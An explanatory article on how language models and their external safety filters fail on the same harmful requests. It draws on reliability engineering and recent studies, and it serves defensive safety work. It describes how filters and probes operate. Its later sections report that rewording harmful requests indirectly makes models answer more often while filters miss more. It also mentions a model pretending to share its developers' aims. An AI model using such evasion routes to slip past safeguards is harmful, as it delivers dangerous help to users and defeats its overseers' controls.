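# Correlated blind spots between language models and their external safety filters

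## What does it mean for a model and its filter to fail together?

People sometimes ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for help with something dangerous, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that deploy these models usually both train them to refuse such requests and place safety filters around them. These filters are classifiers, separate programs that label what users send in and what the model sends back as safe or unsafe. The model behind the filters is called the guarded model.

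A joint failure is a single case in which the model answers a harmful request and the filter lets it through. The filter is meant for requests the model fails to refuse, so its value depends on which requests it catches. If it misses the same requests that the model wrongly answers, the two have a correlated blind spot, and the system is barely safer than the model alone.

### How a model learns to refuse

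In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and at the end of it the model has no consistent tendency to refuse any kind of request. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the usual next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If the human raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, harmful replies become less probable. A common variant replaces some or all of the human judgments with those of another AI, which applies a written set of rules.

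Safety training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests but doesn't guarantee it. The training examples cover only some dangerous requests, and the model has to generalise to the rest. It also picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. To allow for this, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) put each of 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, eight times, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. By that standard, the model answered 60 requests, or 9.3%.

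### What the filters read

An input filter reads the user's request before the guarded model does, and an output filter reads the model's response before the user does. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems handle safety this way, and each filter has to run separately from the main model, which takes additional compute. Many filters are themselves language models trained to judge text, called guard models. Filters can be detached from the model they guard. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a single model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ in their level of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

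An input filter checks a request without the model's response, and an output filter checks the response without the request, so a harmful answer may look innocent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers exploited the output filter's weakness by getting the model to disguise what it wrote. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that reads the response in the context of the request. Successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half, while the computation required rose by 50%.

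An activation probe is a small classifier that checks a language model's internal activations, rather than the text, for signs of harm. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model produces at every step as it processes a conversation. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes almost no extra computation. In Anthropic's current design, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful stage. The whole system adds roughly 1% to the computing bill, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

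### Where to set the threshold

A filter typically scores each item and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful items that the filter flags, but it also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. Moving the threshold trades missed harmful items for false positives or the reverse, so developers need a better filter to reduce both. Recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, since a filter that flags everything has perfect recall.

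Karne made the filters in that study comparable by setting each threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On a service that handles ten million harmless requests a day, that rate would mean 100,000 interruptions a day. Anthropic's probe-based system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of live use, which would mean 5,000. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guard models, singles out PolyGuard-8B as one of the better balanced. That model missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of harmless ones, which would mean about 911,000 interruptions a day. The three rates come from different data, so the comparison is rough.

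Companies adjust the threshold according to the risks they fear most. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity filters to block many requests that were probably benign, with a much larger "safety margin" than for any earlier model. Two months later, the company relaxed its biology filters, which users with ordinary health questions had been triggering. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut switches to a weaker model after biology questions by about 85%.

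### One request, four outcomes

Suppose someone sends a harmful biology request to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards that would apply. The model has had refusal training in biology, so it will most likely decline. If it starts to answer instead, activation probes run as it writes in higher-risk uses. If the probes detect a pattern that points to harmful content, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks it or lets it continue.

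A two-tier monitor also scans the messages in every conversation. The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the subject is sensitive (biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity). Anything on those subjects goes to a slower guard model, which compares the response with a list of threat types and blocks it if the risk is high.

To count failures, we can treat the filters as a single filter that flags an exchange if any of them does. Each request then ends in one of four ways.

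| | Filter flags | Filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarded model refuses** | No harm. Either safeguard would have been enough. | No harm. The refusal makes the miss irrelevant. |
| **Guarded model answers** | No harm. The filter alone prevents it. | Joint failure. The harmful answer reaches the user. |

A company cannot fill in this table from its live traffic, because when an input filter blocks a request, the model never gets to answer it. Researchers therefore test the two safeguards separately, by sending the requests to the model with the filters off and running the filters on the same requests. They also have to read the model's answers because, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes, a prompt that passes a filter does harm only if it also elicits something harmful.

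A recent case shows requests moving between the cells. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biology filters off rarely refused the requests in one of the tests, while every variant with full production safeguards refused them. Those requests were in the lower left cell, where the filters provided almost all the protection. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every one of them even without the filters.

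### The multiplication argument

Engineers call stacking safeguards "defence in depth". Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to AI from fields such as nuclear power in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. AI companies now use the term too. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside the filters on Fable 5.

The case for stacking safeguards rests on arithmetic that Dung and Mai illustrate with round numbers. A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. If ten much worse safeguards each fail one time in ten, and harm occurs only when all ten fail at once, multiplying their failure rates gives a risk of 0.0000000001, or one in ten billion. The risk with the ten poor safeguards seems to be a hundred million times lower than with the single good one.

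The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't make the next one's more likely. Dung and Mai also consider the opposite extreme, where each of the ten safeguards fails exactly when the others do. The risk is then 0.1, and nine of the safeguards contribute nothing. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and engineers in other industries have developed formulas for this partial dependence.

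The US nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth, quoted by Ee and colleagues, specifies layers that are "independent and redundant". Independence is harder to arrange than redundancy. Ee and colleagues also describe an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving a single switch. Ee and colleagues conclude that a handful of layers may be too few, but the accident also shows that one event can remove two layers together.

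Dung and Mai examined how far this worry applies to AI safety methods by working out which of seven conditions would defeat each of seven methods. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Training on AI feedback was vulnerable to six of the seven conditions, and training on human feedback was vulnerable to five of those six. Dung and Mai attribute much of this overlap to the two methods' shared training pipeline. They also conclude that a less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances.

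Their analysis, which they call exploratory, relies on argument and includes no experiments. It also leaves out monitoring, including the filters discussed here, so it provides reasoning about shared failures but no evidence on whether a model and its filter fail together.

OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", according to its system card. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not remove everything the two have in common. The activation probes still use the guarded model's internal activations, and OpenAI decides what counts as dangerous for every layer. The card reports the model's refusals and the monitor's detections from separate evaluations. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the rate of joint failure only if the failures are independent.

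### Which miss rate counts

Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful requests. The model answers 100 of them, and its filter misses 200. The filter's recall is 80% whichever requests it misses, but the number of joint failures depends on how many of the missed requests the model answers. If the failures are independent, the filter misses 20 of the 100 answered requests, so there are 20 joint failures. If the model refuses all 200 missed requests, there are no joint failures. If the missed requests include all 100 that the model answers, there are 100 joint failures, as many harmful answers as with no filter.

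The three cases differ in the filter's miss rate on answered requests, which is 20% in the first, zero in the second and 100% in the third. The rate of joint failure is always the share of requests that the model answers multiplied by this miss rate, whether or not the model's and filter's failures are independent. As Karne points out, catching a request that the model would have refused anyway adds nothing. The distinction between answered and refused requests matters more because all seven filters in Karne's main comparison caught a smaller share of the answered ones.

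Karne's rule holds for stopping the current exchange, but a flag on a refused request can still be useful if the company acts on it later. OpenAI, for example, reviews and sometimes bans accounts that reach certain risk thresholds in its monitoring. The flag can also matter because a model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt.

When a model refuses, its response contains nothing harmful, so an output filter's only possible mistake is a false alarm. The filter's recall is therefore meaningful only on harmful answers that the guarded model actually gives. A test on harmful text from another model measures the filter on answers it may never receive.

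The useful miss rate is therefore a property of a specific model and filter together, not of the filter alone. Retraining the guarded model changes which requests it answers, which may make an unchanged filter much more or much less valuable.

### Why suspicion falls on low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text in models' training data, though there is no agreed cut-off. Zulu and Scots Gaelic are common examples, and English is at the opposite extreme.

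These languages are the standard suspected case of joint failure because a shortage of training examples could weaken both safeguards at once. Models learn what to refuse, and filters what to flag, from examples. If hardly any of those examples are in Zulu, both have to apply what they learned in other languages, and both may do so badly on the same request. The separate training OpenAI describes would not help much here, since two separately assembled datasets can easily lack the same language.

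The shortage could also affect the model and its filter unevenly. The worst case is a large guarded model that has picked up enough Zulu to give a competent answer, paired with a much smaller filter that cannot follow the question. If the model itself understands too little Zulu to give a useful answer, a miss by the filter does no great harm. Researchers can test the suspicion fairly cleanly by translating requests, because translation changes the language of a request but leaves what it asks for roughly the same.

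## How do engineers calculate the risk of joint failure?

Engineers had to estimate how often safeguards fail together long before AI companies did. Nuclear engineers, whose plants have backup pumps, valves and generators, work mainly from records of past failures. Software engineers rarely have such records for a new program, so they developed a theory based on how difficult each input is. Both approaches correct the estimate produced by simply multiplying failure rates, but the software theory suits a language model and its filter much better.

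### The beta-factor model

A plant has two identical backup pumps, each with a probability Q = 5% of failing when needed. A worn bearing stops only one pump, but if a technician fits the wrong seal to both, both fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a pump's failures whose cause also disables the other pump.

The plant can lose both pumps in two ways. A shared cause can disable them together, with probability βQ. Alternatively, each pump can fail for its own reason. Each does so with probability (1 − β)Q, and since the reasons are unrelated, we can multiply this probability by itself. Adding the two gives:

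joint failure = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The sum slightly overcounts, because joint failures from shared and separate causes occasionally coincide, but the error is negligible at these rates. If β is 0.1, meaning that one failure in ten has a shared cause, the shared causes contribute 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the separate causes contribute 0.045² = 0.002025. The total is about 0.0070, almost three times the 0.0025 expected if all failures were independent.

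Assuming independence understates joint failures by a larger factor as the pumps become more reliable. Suppose engineers reduce Q fifty-fold, from 0.05 to 0.001. If the pumps failed independently, joint failures would become 2,500 times rarer, at one in a million. With β still at 0.1, they become only about 70 times rarer, at roughly one in 10,000, because the shared-cause term shrinks in proportion to Q, not Q².

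The same limit applies to adding more safeguards. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all ten, the risk that Dung and Mai's ten poor safeguards fail together is about 0.01, no better than with their single good safeguard.

With more than two components, the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. Real shared causes often disable only some. A bad batch of seals, for example, might stop two pumps out of four. The alpha-factor model, which nuclear risk analysts use widely, allows for this by giving a separate fraction to the failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to the whole group. For a single pair it adds no information, because an event disables either one component or both. But it counts failure events rather than component failures, so a β of 0.1 means that about 5.3% of events disable both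 pumps, since each such event accounts for two pump failures.

Both models work best for identical parts. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause. These components are usually alike in function, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. Analysts often simplify the calculation by treating all the components in a group as identical. The NRC has warned that, even for ordinary plant equipment, modelling uncertainties can exaggerate the potential for common-cause failure.

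A guarded model and its filter have different failure rates, so no single Q or β applies to both. If a model answers 100 harmful requests, its filter misses 200, and 50 requests are on both lists, then half of the model's failures are shared, but only a quarter of the filter's are.

The idea of a cause that disables both safeguards also fits language models and filters poorly. The wrong seal stops both pumps every time, whereas a request in Zulu may make the model more likely to answer and the filter more likely to miss it, without making either certain. Finally, engineers can estimate β from years of records on similar pumps, but a company that replaces its model every few months never builds up a comparable record for any one pair of model and filter.

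### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Software engineers encountered the problem through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority result. The method relies on the assumption that teams working separately will make different mistakes. By the mid-1980s, Airbus had put two separately developed programs in the flap controls of its A310 airliner.

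Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a trusted reference program's.

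Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson compared the 1,255 inputs on which two or more programs failed with the number expected if the programs failed independently. Under independence, the programs' individual failure rates give the chance that none fails on an input and the chance that exactly one does. Subtracting both from one gives the chance that two or more fail. With the published failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million, so the actual number was ten times as high. Under independence, the count would typically vary by only about 11 between experiments, so chance can't explain the difference.

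The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so the overlap did not arise because students at the same university had the same teachers. In a million tests, one program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, both programs would have failed on the same input about twice, but this happened 325 times.

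About half of all the faults affected two or more programs, and these shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not in arithmetic of limited precision. Others knew that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities.

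These were small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application and do not call the method useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that, averaged across all possible groups of three programs from the same experiment, majority voting was about ten times as reliable as a single program. Dependence therefore reduced the benefit of redundancy but did not remove it, although some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

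Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, language models with tools for writing and running code. It kept the original specification, the 200-test screening and the million random inputs. Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, attempted the task in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

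That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students, but it doesn't show that the AI programs were more independent, because the count includes an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The programs' failures overlapped more than this count suggests. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the programs came from different agent systems. The most common error was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

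Ron and colleagues found that voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

The result extends beyond the unusual missile problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five programming languages. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of solutions to a problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability expected if their failures were independent, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the models' instructions made hardly any difference.

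The calculation behind the 65.9% treats every test as equally likely to cause a failure, although some tests are harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues therefore analysed extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, separately. Among these, an even higher share of pairs, about 72%, failed together more often than chance would predict. Separating the extreme inputs reduces the problem, but tests within each group still vary in difficulty. Differences in difficulty explain much of the dependence.

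### How uneven difficulty makes failures coincide

Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the task they found hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. A year earlier, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had shown mathematically why such shared difficulty matters.

Their central idea later became known as the difficulty function. If thousands of programmers each wrote a program to the same specification, the difficulty θ(x) of an input x would be the share of those programs that fail on it. An input that every program handles correctly has a difficulty of 0, and one that 70% of them fail on has a difficulty of 0.7.

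Now pick two of these programs at random. The programmers worked separately, so on a given input x the chance that both programs fail is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². To find how often both fail in normal use, we average θ(x)² over all the inputs that users send, giving common inputs more weight. The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, a measure of how widely the quantity is spread. So:

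joint failure = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the product of the two programs' failure rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee therefore prove that independently written programs fail independently only in that case. In any realistic task, some inputs are harder than others, so multiplying the failure rates underestimates the risk that both programs fail.

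If we don't know which input arrived, the first program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, so the second program is more likely to fail too. This happens even though neither programmer copied the other or caused the other's mistakes.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate how large the effect can be with an imaginary program that receives only five different inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and their difficulties (the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on each) range from 0.1 to 0.7. Overall, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself predicts that two programs will fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. Once the first program has failed, the chance that the second also fails is 64%.

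In the example, adding a third program reduces total failure only from 0.37% to 0.24%, because most inputs that cause the first two to fail also cause the third to fail. If the programs failed independently, the third would make total failure about 170 times rarer. Stacked safety filters have the same problem if they all tend to fail on the same requests.

The formula gives the average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written, and any particular pair may do better or worse. It is also hard to apply directly because, as Littlewood and colleagues note, measuring the difficulty of even one input would take a large number of independently written programs. Engineers have mostly used the result as a warning that they have to test the two programs together, since programs that each fail once in a thousand times don't necessarily fail together once in a million.

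### When the two safeguards differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same process produces both programs, so an input is equally difficult for each. A guarded model and its filter come from different processes, often with different training data and sizes, so the analysis has to be extended to cover them. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends it to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods.

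Each safeguard now has its own difficulty function. Let m(x) be the probability that the model answers harmful request x, and f(x) the probability that the filter misses it. If the two failures are independent for any given request, the chance of both is m(x) × f(x). Averaging over all harmful requests gives:

joint failure = (mean of m × mean of f) + covariance of m and f

The covariance measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together. It is positive if the filter tends to miss the requests that the model tends to answer. It is negative if the filter works best on those requests, and joint failures are then rarer than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and Miller point out that this is possible in theory. If m and f are identical, the covariance becomes a variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

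This formula also fits refusals and filters, because a harmful answer gets through only if both fail. Littlewood and colleagues concentrate on systems with the same structure, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown, where two separate channels monitor the reactor and either can stop it alone. N-version programs usually decide by vote instead.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the formula to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it for flaws, and explains when the covariance is positive or zero. If a single underlying difficulty affects both safeguards, so that whatever is harder for one is never easier for the other, the covariance cannot be negative. In practice it will be positive unless one safeguard performs equally well on every kind of request. For example, a filter that misses 5% of every kind of request has zero covariance with any model,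 however much the model's failure rate varies.

Ghanem argues that shared training data increases the covariance. A coding model produces certain flaws because they resemble ordinary code in its training data, and a checker trained on the same data is likely to miss them for the same reason. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis and includes no new experiment.

The formula assumes that the two failures are independent for any given request, but AI developers can easily break this assumption. Suppose a company uses the guarded model's judgments to label the filter's training examples. If the model wrongly treats a particular request as harmless, the filter may learn the same error. Joint failures would then exceed even the formula's estimate, because the safeguards would share specific mistakes as well as have difficulty with the same kinds of requests.

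### Measuring overlap with phi

A researcher who tests a real model and filter usually has no difficulty functions to work with, only two yes-or-no records for each request: whether the model answered it and whether the filter missed it. Phi (φ) is the correlation between two such records. Let p be the share of requests that the model answers, q the share that the filter misses, and J the share on which both happen. Then:

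φ = (J − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The numerator is the actual rate of joint failure minus the rate expected if the two safeguards failed independently. Dividing by the denominator keeps phi between −1 and 1. A phi of 0 means no association, and a phi of 1 means the safeguards fail on exactly the same requests. If a study reports phi and the two failure rates, we can calculate the rate of joint failure as pq plus phi times the denominator.

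Phi can reach 1 only if the two safeguards fail on exactly the same requests, which requires equal failure rates. In the earlier test set of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 100 and the filter misses 200. Even if the filter misses every request the model answers, phi is only 0.67, because the filter also misses 100 requests that the model refuses. With no joint failures, phi is −0.17.

If the model's failure rate p is lower than the filter's miss rate q, the highest possible phi is √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))). For a model that answers 2% of harmful requests and a filter that misses 20%, this maximum is 0.29. A phi of 0.29 would then mean that the filter misses every harmful request the model answers, though someone used to correlations in other fields might take it for a weak association.

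In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a mistake about points on a straight line caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37, all of which were among the 231. This is the largest overlap possible with those failure counts, yet phi is only 0.40. A reported phi therefore means little without the two failure rates.

### An invented example with two languages

Suppose a model receives 100,000 harmful requests, 95% of them in English and 5% in one low-resource language. In English, the model answers 2% and the filter misses 5%. In the other language, the model answers 50% and the filter misses 60%. Within each language, the two failures are independent.

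| | English | Low-resource language | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests** | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| **Model answers** | 1,900 (2%) | 2,500 (50%) | 4,400 (4.4%) |
| **Filter misses** | 4,750 (5%) | 3,000 (60%) | 7,750 (7.75%) |
| **Joint failures** | 95 (0.1%) | 1,500 (30%) | 1,595 (1.6%) |

An analyst who saw only the overall failure rates would multiply 4.4% by 7.75% and expect joint failures on 0.34% of requests, or 341. The true number is 1,595, 4.7 times as many. Of these, 94% are in the language that accounts for 5% of requests. The filter misses 7.75% of all harmful requests but 36% of those that the model answers. The correlation between the two failures (phi) is about 0.23.

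The 1,254 joint failures that multiplication misses come from the covariance between the model's failures and the filter's. With two groups, the covariance is the product of the two groups' shares of requests, the difference in the model's failure rates between the groups, and the difference in the filter's. Here that is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.48 × 0.55, or 0.01254. If any of these numbers is zero, so is the covariance. For example, if the filter missed 5% of requests in both languages, there would be 220 joint failures, the same number that multiplying the overall failure rates gives, even though the model would still be far weaker in the second language.

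The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the filter flagged every request in the low-resource language. It would then miss 4.75% of harmful requests overall. Multiplying the two failure rates would give 209 expected joint failures, but only the 95 in English would occur. That would be better than independence, as in Littlewood and Miller's theory, but the company would also block every harmless request in that language.

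In this example, the variation in difficulty between languages is enough to make the model's and the filter's failures dependent. No single fault disables both, and they need not share any training data. Once we know the language of a request, knowing that the model answered it doesn't help us predict whether the filter missed it.

A positive phi therefore does not show that two safeguards share a flaw or a data source. In the example, phi is zero within each of the two languages. If phi stayed positive within a language, something other than language would have to explain it, perhaps the subject of the requests or how the safeguards were trained.

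Phi also doesn't show how many times higher the joint failure rate is than the product of the separate failure rates. The two student programs that failed together on 325 inputs have a phi of about 0.22, almost the same as in the language example, but they failed together roughly 150 times as often as independence would imply. Ghanem proposes reporting this ratio. It complements phi but, like phi, has a maximum that depends on the failure rates. In the language example, the ratio could not exceed 12.9, even if the filter missed every request that the model answered.

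The example also shows that overall recall can mislead a company about what to fix. Halving the filter's miss rate in English raises overall recall from 92.3% to 94.6% but reduces joint failures only from 1,595 to about 1,550. Halving the miss rate in the low-resource language raises overall recall less, to 93.8%, but reduces joint failures to 845.

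## Do filters miss the requests that the model answers?

In the invented example, the language a request was written in made some requests harder for both safeguards. Karne found a similar effect within English. When harmful requests hinted at their aim instead of stating it, Gemma-4-31B-IT answered far more of them and the filters caught far fewer. The study ran one guarded model and seven filters on the same requests, which makes it possible to measure each filter's recall on the requests that the model answers.

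### One request in three wordings

Karne's 647 harmful requests came from the public test sets Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Each request had three versions. The indirect version implied the aim, the direct version stated it plainly, and the blunt version spelled it out with nothing softened. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two AI judges checked that the versions asked for the same thing and that each was clearly more explicit than the last. If the versions failed, the model tried again.

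Gemma had eight chances to comply with each version, and an AI judge labelled its replies.

Four of the seven filters were guard models that read only the text of the request: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Two were activation probes, one reading the last token (word fragment) of the request and the other the whole input. The seventh, Latent Guard, also reads activations and checks whether they are closer to the average for 100 harmful requests or for 100 harmless ones. Karne set each filter's threshold once, at a 1% false-positive rate, and kept it for all three wordings.

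### Recall on answered requests

Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt form, 71 in direct form and 340 in indirect form. The filters flagged the indirect versions less often than the blunt ones. Qwen3Guard's rate fell from 99% to 40%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 94% to 15%.

The table shows how the filters did on the indirect versions. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer form. The last column counts how many of these the filter missed in a wording that Gemma answered. The phi values follow from the published recall figures.

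| Filter | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Phi | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard 3** | 26% | 4% | 0.31 | 321 |
| **Qwen3Guard** | 55% | 26% | 0.30 | 245 |
| **WildGuard** | 63% | 47% | 0.16 | 177 |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard** | 63% | 55% | 0.08 | 153 |
| **Linear probe** | 67% | 21% | 0.46 | 270 |
| **Attention probe** | 71% | 22% | 0.49 | 259 |
| **Latent Guard** | 66% | 24% | 0.42 | 261 |

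Every filter caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered than of those it refused. Karne compares filters by dividing recall on refused requests by recall on answered ones. Llama Guard 3 has the highest ratio, 6.4, which makes it look the most dependent on Gemma. By the phi coefficient, however, the failures of the three filters that read Gemma's activations follow Gemma's most closely. These filters catch about two thirds of the requests Gemma refuses and less than a quarter of those it answers, while Llama Guard 3 misses most indirect requests in both groups.

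The best performer, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught refused and answered requests at similar rates, but only on the indirect versions. On the direct versions, it caught 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones. Its verdicts also varied between runs, so Karne ran it three times and used the majority verdict.

AUROC, a common summary of a filter's quality, does not show these misses. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard scored 0.96 on the indirect requests but missed 53% of those that Gemma answered. A filter can rank harmful requests above most harmless ones and still leave many of them below a threshold set high enough to let 99% of harmless traffic through.

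Lowering the thresholds reduces the number of missed requests but produces many more false positives. Even at a 10% false-positive rate, the four guard models missed on average more than a third of the 344 requests, and all seven filters still caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. When Karne reset the thresholds using a second collection of real conversations, the gap widened for every filter.

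### How much of the overlap comes from wording?

The method from the two-language example also applies here, with the three wordings in place of the languages. Across all 1,941 versions, Gemma answered 423 and Qwen3Guard missed about 470. If these failures were independent, Gemma would have answered about 100 of the versions that Qwen3Guard missed, but the published figures imply that it answered about 280.

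If the failures were independent within each wording, there would be about 210 joint failures. Differences between the three wordings therefore account for a little under two thirds of the excess. The rest arises among requests with the same level of explicitness, perhaps because the levels are coarse or because some subjects are harder for both safeguards. The experiment used the three wordings equally often, but nobody knows how often people with harmful aims phrase their requests indirectly, so these totals don't give a rate of joint failure for a real service.

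### Are indirect requests simply milder?

Karne checked whether the indirect versions ask for something less harmful, which would make Gemma right to answer them and the filters right to let them through. Two people compared the three versions of 100 requests and judged that they asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases. More importantly, Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original request, not the softened one. Two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the 344 requests. If anything, the automated graders undercounted harmful answers, since human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

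This is good evidence that most of the answers did real harm, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between answered and refused requests. Within one wording, the answered and refused requests are different, and Gemma may answer the milder ones. Karne therefore repeated the comparison within eight categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. Taken together, the four guard models caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones in every category. The pattern reversed in four of the 32 combinations of guard model and category, mostly in small groups or by narrow margins. Differences in severity within a category could still contribute to the gap.

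The rewriting also changed more than vocabulary, so "explicitness" here covers several changes. An indirect version could frame the request differently, and it was typically the longest of the three. The human annotators usually recognised the indirect version as the least explicit, but they often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so the comparison between those two is weaker.

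Results are more mixed across a larger set of models. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 370 harmful requests in five forms. Indirect framing did not significantly increase harmful answers in any of the models, and in DeepSeek-V3 it cut the rate from 18.9% to 6.8%.

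Part of the disagreement may come from how the requests were rewritten. An AI judge found that only 82.4% of Zhou and colleagues' indirect versions preserved the original intent, so some of them were probably milder. Karne kept only sets of requests that passed the check on intent, and gave the model eight chances to comply instead of one. Zhou and colleagues also used a different baseline, the original wording. Against that baseline, Karne's increase is from 60 answered requests to 340, or less than sixfold. Four of Zhou and colleagues' five models refused indirect requests less often, but harmful answers rose only slightly in two of the four and fell in the other two. Softer wording seems to make many models less likely to refuse, but its effect on harmful answers varies by model.

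### Does the gap appear with other models?

Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the guarded model. It answered 482 of the indirect requests and 27 of the blunt ones. For 470 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered the indirect one. The best of the four guard models missed 195 of these 470, and the graders rated Qwen's answers to 186 of those as harmful.

The gap in recall was smaller, however, and almost disappeared for gpt-oss-safeguard. The guard models caught refused indirect requests 1.0 to 3.4 times as often as answered ones, compared with 1.1 to 6.4 times for Gemma. The requests and the guard models' verdicts were identical in the two tests, so the difference comes entirely from which requests each model answered. This confirms that a filter's useful recall depends on the model it is paired with. The second test is only partly independent of the first, since any peculiarity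 in the rewritten requests would affect both.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) separately tested this with different requests and 15 open models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 4.2 times as often as answered ones, and the ratios for filters that read activations just before the reply ranged from 4.1 to 6.4.

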